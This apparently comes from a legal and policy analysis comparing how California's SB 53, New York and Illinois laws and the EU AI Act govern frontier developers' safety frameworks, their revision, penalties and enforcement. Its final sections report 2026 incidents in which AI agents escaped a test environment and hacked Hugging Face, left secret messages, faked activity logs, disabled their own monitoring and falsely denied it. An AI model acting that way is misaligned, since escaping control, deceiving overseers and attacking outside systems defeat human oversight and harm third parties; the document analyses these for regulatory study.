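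OpenAI still has the older kind of clause, which lets it relax safeguards that a competitor doesn't match. In a legally binding framework, such a clause can be more useful to a developer than the freedom to amend. A developer that relies on the clause has not modified its framework, so SB 53's 30-day rule and its duty to justify changes don't apply. OpenAI promises to announce publicly if it relaxes safeguards this way, but another developer could write a clause without that promise.

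The Code makes this harder, because Measure 4.2 bars a signatory from proceeding with unacceptable risks and has no exception for what competitors do. A signatory could try to include competitors' conduct in its test of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that test to the AI Office.

### Was the revised policy legally binding?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not the framework that SB 53 regulates. To comply with the law, Anthropic relies on its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A footnote in version 3.0 assigns the law's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks".

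SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic's February revision even if the voluntary policy had been binding too, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, within the 30 days the law allows.

In December, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". A developer can still make a material change to its framework under the law, but it must announce and explain the change.

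The compliance framework may have changed too. Anthropic's December description of it covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the company's transparency page (Anthropic (2026)) had added "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must consider. The addition could reflect an amendment to the framework or just a fuller description of it. If Anthropic did add a category of risk to the framework, the change was probably material, in which case SB 53 required the company to publish a justification even though the change made the framework stronger.

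### A footnote about insiders

A smaller revision shows why the meaning of "material" matters. On 14 May 2025, before SB 53 was finalized, Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, and the new footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. That same month, Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

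Anthropic called this a minor revision and logged the change publicly. But someone worried about an employee stealing a model's weights might consider it important. Under SB 53, the developer would first judge whether the change was material, and if it decided that it wasn't, it would not have to publish a justification. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive the new text and a changelog either way. It could then ask whether the standard still met the Code's requirement to protect against insider threats.

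### One change under two laws

Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, promises in its framework that two outside teams will test any model above its biological threshold before release. On 1 June 2027, its leadership approves a new version that requires only one team. On 10 June, Harrow releases an upgraded model that only one outside team has tested.

In California, Harrow has until 1 July to publish the new framework and its justification. SB 53 does not expressly settle which version Harrow must follow on 10 June. If the new framework applies from the day Harrow adopts it, the release is lawful even though the old one is still on Harrow's website. The attorney general could argue that the law requires compliance with a *published* framework, so the old version applies until Harrow replaces it, and that leaving it online misleads the public. This seems the better reading, because otherwise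 a developer could remove any inconvenient safeguard the day before a release. A cautious lawyer would advise Harrow to publish the new framework before the release.

In the EU, Harrow must give the AI Office the full new text by 8 June, with a changelog. It does not need the office's approval, but its Framework must still be state-of-the-art. If leading developers normally use two teams, the office has reason to question the change.

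Harrow's justification also matters more in the EU. If Harrow explains that a competitor uses only one team, that satisfies California law as long as it's true, but it would be a weak justification to the AI Office because it doesn't show that the risks of Harrow's model are acceptable. A record of several tests in which the second team found nothing new would be much better.

Suppose that in September 2027 a competitor's similar model nearly escapes its test environment, in a way that casts doubt on Harrow's own safeguards. The Code would require Harrow to reassess its Framework then, although it could otherwise have waited until 15 March 2028, a year after it first placed its model on the EU market. California would require nothing extra unless Harrow's own framework lists such an event as a trigger. Harrow could avoid running two processes by applying the EU rules everywhere. METR (2025)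 has drafted a template that combines SB 53's requirements with the Code's and includes a chapter on updates, which covers assessment triggers, the contents of the assessment and the changelog.

### Should the law forbid weakening?

One argument for letting developers revise their frameworks freely is that evidence changes. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months. The company once finished three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months after finding that the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. A strict rule against weakening might have kept the three-month schedule in place. It would also have required a regulator to decide whether fewer but better tests made the policy weaker, and many changes involve a similar trade-off.

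A rule against weakening would also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that could never withdraw a commitment would commit only to what it was sure of achieving under the worst conditions. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They would rather a company openly drop a promise it won't follow than keep it.

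On the other side, companies face the most pressure to weaken a framework when models are becoming more dangerous and competition is most intense, which is also when safeguards matter most. Freedom to amend a framework also weakens the duty to follow it, since a developer that expects to break a commitment can delete it first. Anthropic's own argument supports regulation too, because if a company can't maintain strong safeguards when its rivals lack them, a law that binds all the rivals solves the problem.

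But that argument supports a common minimum, as in the bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It is a poor reason to freeze each company's framework at its current level, because a freeze would hold the developers with the most ambitious commitments to the strictest rules and reward those that had promised least.

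A more modest reform would require developers to publish material changes to their frameworks before the changes take effect, with an exception for urgent safety improvements. Developers could still revise them, but employees, customers and regulators could object before a company released a model under weaker rules.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature on updating the law itself, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still describe the leading edge of AI, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes companies with ample resources.

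It must consider comparable thresholds elsewhere and follow a federal definition as far as is consistent with the act's purposes. It must also consult industry, academics, government bodies and the open-source community. The definitions should be simple, and a company should ideally be able to tell before it starts training a model whether the law will apply.

A computing threshold is simple and lets a company know early whether it is covered, but it can miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. A test based on capabilities would catch that model, but often only after training.

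The review could also narrow the law. If many ordinary companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, the department could recommend a higher threshold to keep the law focused on the frontier. Developers below the new threshold would no longer need a framework, even if their models were more capable than those the law covered in 2026.

The yearly review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" or the rules on updating frameworks. The legislature can change these too, but no one is required to advise it each year on whether it should.

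The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review the chapter itself regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A revised chapter could change what signatories must do, while California's yearly review concerns only which companies and models the law covers.

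## Who supervises, and what are the penalties?

State attorneys general enforce the three US laws and can seek up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million in New York and Illinois. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test the developer's model and have it taken off the market. The repealed climate duty in the CSDDD had the highest maximum fine, which every member state had to set at 5% of turnover or more.

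### One office gets the reports and another sues

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. It also receives the confidential summaries on internal use, but has no express duty to review them. From 1 January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Under SB 53, the office has no power to inspect a developer, demand a document, test a model or impose a fine.

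Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. It applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 adds no investigative powers, so the attorney general has to use his general ones, such as the subpoena power he used in 2026.

This arrangement separates the office that learns of problems from the one that can act on them. Cal OES may forward incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't have to. Illinois avoids this by requiring developers to report incidents to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency. New York's office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general.

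That office, inside the Department of Financial Services, is the closest any of the three states comes to a specialist AI supervisor. It can write rules, and the developers pay its costs. But it can impose penalties itself only for breaches involving the disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), after notice and a hearing, it may charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a statement or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any fees owed.

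A large developer that went a full year without a statement would owe $365,000. That is a small penalty for violating the law's ban on running a frontier model in New York without one. The attorney general could probably seek much more by treating the missing statement as a document the developer failed to transmit.

New York's attorney general must go to court to penalize a developer for breaking its framework. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March amendment replaced that version, but Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), an entry in an online legal database, reproduces the old text.

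Illinois uses the same scale of $1 million and then $3 million, and also applies it to a developer that skips the annual audit. Its emergency management agency can charge $1,000 a day over disclosure statements, as New York's office can. The civil penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, which may give that office a small incentive to bring cases. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning.

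These civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer could lie about catastrophic risk without facing them. The law firm Davis Polk points out this gap in New York's act.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to start by requesting documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

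Under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is useful because a developer that knew the tests could train a later version to pass them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the past 12 months.

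*Article 93* lets the European Commission request new safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined. If the provider offers its own safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The US state acts give no state agency a comparable power to make negotiated commitments binding.

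In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The Commission based its rules on two provisions of the AI Act, which authorise arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither mentions interim orders, so a provider whose release was blocked would probably challenge this power in court.

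The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. SB 53 doesn't require proof of fault when a developer breaks its framework, so on paper it is easier to enforce, though its penalties are smaller.

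Article 101 of the EU AI Act also requires the European Commission to consider commitments made under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. The provision doesn't specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine. The sensible reading is that a signatory gets credit for commitments it kept, and that broken ones could count against it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did.

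### Who would have checked a climate plan

As adopted, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the CSDDD, left supervision to national authorities. Member states had to empower these authorities to demand information, investigate companies, order them to end a breach and fine them. Their specific task for transition plans was to supervise "adoption and design".

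An authority could therefore have checked whether a steelmaker's plan met Article 22's content requirements, for instance whether its investment figures matched the planned actions. A steelmaker that had a well-designed plan but never ordered the equipment would have passed this check, and the authority would have needed some other reason to look further.

Anyone with objective grounds to think a company was breaking the rules could submit a "substantiated concern", which the authority had to assess and answer with reasons. The Midas Project had no such right when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, so California's attorney general could ignore the complaint.

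During the Omnibus negotiations, some member states' governments wanted to keep Article 22 and others wanted to delete it. The Council of the European Union (2025), which represents those governments, proposed a compromise in which companies would still have had to adopt a transition plan and authorities could have advised them on its design and implementation. The final law deleted Article 22.

The Omnibus also changed the fines for the duties that remain. Originally, each member state had to set its maximum fine at 5% or more of a company's net worldwide turnover. The amended directive caps fines at 3%, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Member states set the penalties for breaching the separate CSRD duty to disclose a transition plan.

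Bank supervisors have kept stronger powers over climate plans. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise the rest. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, a supervisor can require a bank to strengthen the targets and measures in its prudential plan. It can also make the bank hold more capital. Because this is expensive, the supervisor can put pressure on a bank without proving a violation in court.

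The ECB has already penalised banks over climate risk. In November 2025 it announced a penalty of €187,650 for the Spanish bank ABANCA, which had missed a deadline to assess how much climate and environmental risks mattered to its business. In early 2026 it imposed a penalty of about €7.6 million on the French bank Crédit Agricole for a similar failure. Neither case concerned carrying out a transition plan. In both, the ECB had issued a specific decision ordering the bank to do a risk assessment and then charged it for each day of delay, which no US state agency can do to an AI developer over its framework.

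### The maximum penalty as a share of turnover

The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with a turnover of 500 million and one with 40 billion, treating dollars and euros as equal.

| Regime | Maximum | Turnover of 500 million | Turnover of 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 1 million (0.2%) | 1 million (0.0025%) |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 1 million (0.2%) | 1 million (0.0025%) |
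| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 3 million (0.6%) | 3 million (0.0075%) |
| EU AI Act | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | 15 million (3%) | 1.2 billion (3%) |
| CSDDD as adopted | National maximum of at least 5% | At least 25 million (5%) | At least 2 billion (5%) |
| CSDDD as amended, with no transition plan duty | 3% | Not covered | 1.2 billion (3%) |
| ECB daily payments | 5% of average daily turnover, for up to six months | About 12.5 million (2.5%) | About 1 billion (2.5%) |

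The US penalties would apply to the smaller company only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

The larger company takes in $1 million in revenue about every 13 minutes, and the smaller one about every 17 and a half hours. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum penalty for the larger company, and New York would have to prove 401.

A fixed cap also deters a company less as it grows, unlike a cap set as a percentage of turnover. In the EU, the fixed cap of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it is higher than 3% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

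The percentages are maximums, and regulators may stay far below them. Crédit Agricole's €7.6 million was less than 0.05% of its annual revenue.

### When one breach lasts for months

The US penalties apply "per violation", and none of the three acts defines a violation. Suppose Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, promises in its framework to monitor two models that it uses in-house. A configuration error turns the monitoring off for 120 days in 2028. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts:

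| Method of counting | Violations | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One for each model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| One for each day | 120 | $120 million | $358 million |

The wording favours counting fewer violations. The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", so a court should probably treat a long breach as a more severe violation, not as many violations. The New York and Illinois legislatures also set a penalty "for each day" for a missing disclosure statement but not for framework violations, which suggests that they didn't intend a daily penalty for those.

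California's attorney general would have a slightly better argument for counting many violations, because SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally. California courts have also accepted high counts under the state's consumer protection laws. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading marketing communication as a separate violation. But the maximum penalty in that case was $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, so a judge may hesitate to count the same way, especially for a single mistake.

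Harrow's most likely maximum is therefore $1 million or $2 million in California. Missing documents are easier to count. If Harrow failed to send four quarterly summaries on internal use, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York.

The $10 million figure depends on reading a "subsequent" violation as any later one, and the statutes don't settle whether that is right. Harrow could argue that the higher rate applies only after a court has found a first violation and the company has ignored that warning. All four summaries would then fall under the $1 million limit.

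In the EU, the Commission sets a single fine that takes into account how long the breach lasted. It normally has five years to act, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years (not counting time spent in court).

The Commission may have more trouble ending a breach than punishing it. Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment", the kind of daily charge the ECB uses, but expressly authorises only fines. If a provider paid its fine and continued the breach, the Commission would probably have to start a new case or ask the provider to withdraw the model.

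### Who else can sue

New York and Illinois expressly rule out a *private right of action*, which is a right for anyone other than the state to sue over a violation. California's SB 53 allows only the attorney general to seek the civil penalty, but it has no clause barring private claims and leaves existing remedies in place. A customer who lost money because a developer broke its framework might try to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. A court could well find that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. Employees have their own right to sue over retaliation.

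People injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim in any of the three states. A developer's failure to follow its framework could help their case by showing that it had identified a precaution and didn't take it. New York's act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else, such as a user, was responsible for the harm. That argument wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, since the state doesn't have to prove harm.

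The AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages against a model's provider. A company that builds its own product on the model (a *downstream provider*) can complain to the AI Office. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the downstream provider's views before closing them.

The CSDDD as adopted imposed civil liability only for failures to prevent or end harm to people or the environment. It gave no one a right to compensation under the directive for a company's failure to follow its climate transition plan. The Omnibus then removed the EU-wide liability rules, as the news site RegFollower reports, and left claims to national law.

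### Do small fines deter?

In purely financial terms, the US penalties are too low to deter violations. Suppose Harrow expects a new model to bring in $300 million a year, and the outside tests it promised in its framework would delay the release by two weeks, postponing about $11.5 million in revenue. Harrow wouldn't lose all of that, since some customers would buy later and the model costs money to run. But skipping the tests could still be profitable even if Harrow were certain to be caught and to pay the full $1 million. The incentive to skip them is far stronger for a developer with $40 billion in revenue.

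Defenders of small fines can reply that a company caught breaking the law faces more than the fine. A lawsuit is public, and the state can obtain internal emails about safety and use them in court. Customers and investors may also react, though studies of how much they react in other industries are not very encouraging for AI.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined the share prices of British firms after regulators announced penalties against them. Beyond the fine itself, the firms lost on average almost nine times its amount in market value. Share prices suffered only when the misconduct had harmed people who dealt with the firm, such as its customers or investors, and not when it had harmed third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) similarly found that companies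 that broke US environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate loss of reputation.

Catastrophic AI risk looks more like pollution than like cheating customers, because most victims of, say, a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its systems has a direct interest in whether the developer can control it. These studies are also about listed companies, and a privately held developer has no daily share price to fall. Its investors could still withhold money or demand changes, but they mostly want the company to grow, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to change that.

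Cal OES must anonymise its annual report, so a developer named in a confidential incident report suffers no public embarrassment unless someone leaks that report or the attorney general sues. The CSDDD handled this better by requiring authorities to publish their penalty decisions and keep them available for at least five years.

None of the three US acts bars a developer that has broken its framework from state contracts. A state could do this through its own purchasing rules, and for a developer with large public-sector sales, losing those contracts could cost much more than the fine.

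## How did the laws apply to the AI hacking incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official told the state legislature that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older than SB 53.

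### What developers must report, and how quickly

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The term covers four kinds of event:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
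- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

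The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that this is too little information for a state to understand a complicated failure.

New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow only 72 hours. Neither law was in force in July.

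Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

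Unlike SB 53, the Code therefore has a category for cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt. But OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable in the EU, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, one public and one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, which makes sense when testing the limits of a model's abilities. This made isolating the test environment essential, but the isolation failed. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

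The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California State Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or software.

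Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. It said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Other developers then looked for similar failures. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had accessed outside organisations' systems, after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access. OpenAI eventually told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

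### Did SB 53 require a report?

Two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, who helps run the homeland security division of Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four categories. The weights category requires death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. The catastrophe category requires mass casualties or over $1 billion in property damage, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below that.

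OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but that is not reportable under SB 53's loss of control category. Like the weights category, it covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. The other losses of control that OpenAI admitted to would not count under this category either, unless someone was hurt.

The deception category is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require injury or damage. The Assembly's background paper left it out, describing the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators who relied on the paper would not have known to ask Snow about the one category that might have applied.

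Arnold and Llerena divide the deception category into three elements and find each of them uncertain.

**Deceptive techniques.** In July, they pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that nobody had yet published evidence of an attempt to hide this. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published such evidence from their investigation. The agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer may use to check on an agent is clearly a deceptive technique against monitoring, so this element now looks satisfied.

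The behaviour must occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to test hacking skills against set targets, not to find out whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, and the wording supports them because it excludes only evaluations meant to provoke the deception itself, which a developer might run every day.

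The most difficult element is **materially increased catastrophic risk**. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises catastrophic risk somewhat, and that an attack with limited financial harm is far from mass injury. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm they caused was smaller than the definition describes, but the deception category covers increased risk even if harm on that scale doesn't occur.

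The word "increased" is also a problem, because SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline. If a developer has already assessed its model as very dangerous, it can argue that an incident only confirmed what it knew. A developer that had been more optimistic would have a weaker argument for not reporting the same event.

Snow's answer was reasonable given what was public on 10 August. The case for treating the attack as reportable became considerably stronger after the METR and Redwood report, although a court could still decide that the last element wasn't met. Cal OES's opinion wouldn't settle the question, since only the attorney general can sue over a missing report.

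A later incident fits the deception category better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself. According to ABC News, one of the agents then falsely denied weakening the monitoring. This happened in ordinary use, so the exception for evaluations seems irrelevant. OpenAI could reply that the agent lied only afterwards and did not use the lie "to subvert" its monitoring. It could also repeat its own account, that the agents had misread routine instructions as permission. The company would still have to consider whether agents that disable their own monitoring demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

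Even if OpenAI had owed California a report in July, the public would probably have learned less from it than from OpenAI's announcement, because incident reports are confidential and Cal OES will publish only anonymised information about them. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. If OpenAI learned of the attack at about the time of Hugging Face's announcement, its own would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

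The 15-day reporting period also runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity as early as May. If that activity had been part of a reportable incident, the state and the company could have disagreed by two months about when the period began.

### Could OpenAI have broken its framework anyway?

A developer must follow its framework, which must cover internal use, whether or not it has anything to report. OpenAI could therefore have violated SB 53 in July even if Snow was right about the reporting threshold.

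The most relevant promise is the clause on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which was at issue in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence in February was that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had not changed the clause by July, that defence would be much weaker for these models, because their agents had kept up an attack for more than two days without human direction.

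OpenAI would probably argue instead that testing a model is different from deploying it, so the clause did not apply during an evaluation. That is a natural reading of "deploy", but it would leave the company's riskiest activity, running a dangerous model with its filters off, outside a promise about internal use. OpenAI could also argue that it had safeguards, including the isolated environment, and that its leadership had reasonably judged them sufficient. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI had promised in the framework to have safeguards that worked or only safeguards that had passed its own review.

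The independent investigation by METR and Redwood researchers provides good evidence of what the agents did, but a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would depend largely on what OpenAI's staff did. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were, how far the security failures extended, or how well OpenAI investigated and fixed them. They also looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July.

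Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, made a broader complaint at the August hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public could read the developers' frameworks, but no state agency was responsible for routinely checking whether they were followed.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. His office, the California Department of Justice, said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September.

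In his complaint, Bonta describes OpenAI's response as publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, about a third of the number it acknowledged to his office.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He makes two main factual allegations. The first is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and for several weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.

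The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53's penalty section, and the opening paragraphs mention neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes no separate claim under SB 53. The closest allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" (California Department of Justice).

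That allegation is ambiguous. If Bonta means the published framework, he is describing a violation of SB 53. If he means unpublished security rules, breaking them would not violate SB 53 unless OpenAI had promised in the framework to follow them. But breaking them could still show that OpenAI's public assurances were false.

The state could also use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, even without naming SB 53 in the caption, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that break other statutes. In the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, Bonta's office had already told the industry that it would apply general law in this way. The advisory emphasises how broadly the legislature wrote the unfair competition statute.

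The public nuisance claim is more unusual. It concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions. This position is hard to reconcile with the view that the July attack fell below SB 53's threshold. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Bonta doesn't have to prove a risk to more than 50 people, and he had three more months of evidence than Snow did. But if he persuades a court that OpenAI's testing endangers hospitals and power grids, Cal OES will find it harder to maintain that similar incidents don't demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

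### What the state wants

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The orders could matter more than the penalties. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty, so a court applying only that section would have no express power to make OpenAI change how it tests models.

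The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation:

| Method of counting | Violations | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One for the Hugging Face attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| One for each of 80 losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| One for each hacking action in July | 17,600 | $88 million |

The second figure is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The third is unlikely, because a court would probably treat the attack as the result of one set of decisions by OpenAI, not as thousands of separate business practices. The claim about misleading statements could bring a larger penalty, because a court could count each statement separately, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

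OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

Other developers' incidents support the argument that the problem is shared. They are a weaker answer to the allegation that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own testing. OpenAI's later openness may count in its favour when a court decides on a remedy, but Bonta disputes how open it has been.

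Four advocacy groups had filed a private lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days earlier. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

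As private plaintiffs, these groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. Bonta doesn't have to meet this requirement because, as attorney general, he can sue on behalf of the public. The groups will probably have to show that the companies' conduct forced them to spend resources they would otherwise have used elsewhere.

### Inquiries in Brussels and Washington

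The European Commission may become the first authority to apply a framework duty directly to these incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in October how they contain and test their models.

Both companies have signed the Code, so the AI Office should already hold the full text of their Frameworks and their Model Reports. The Office could compare the safeguards the companies described with the ones they used. Bonta has to subpoena this sort of material.

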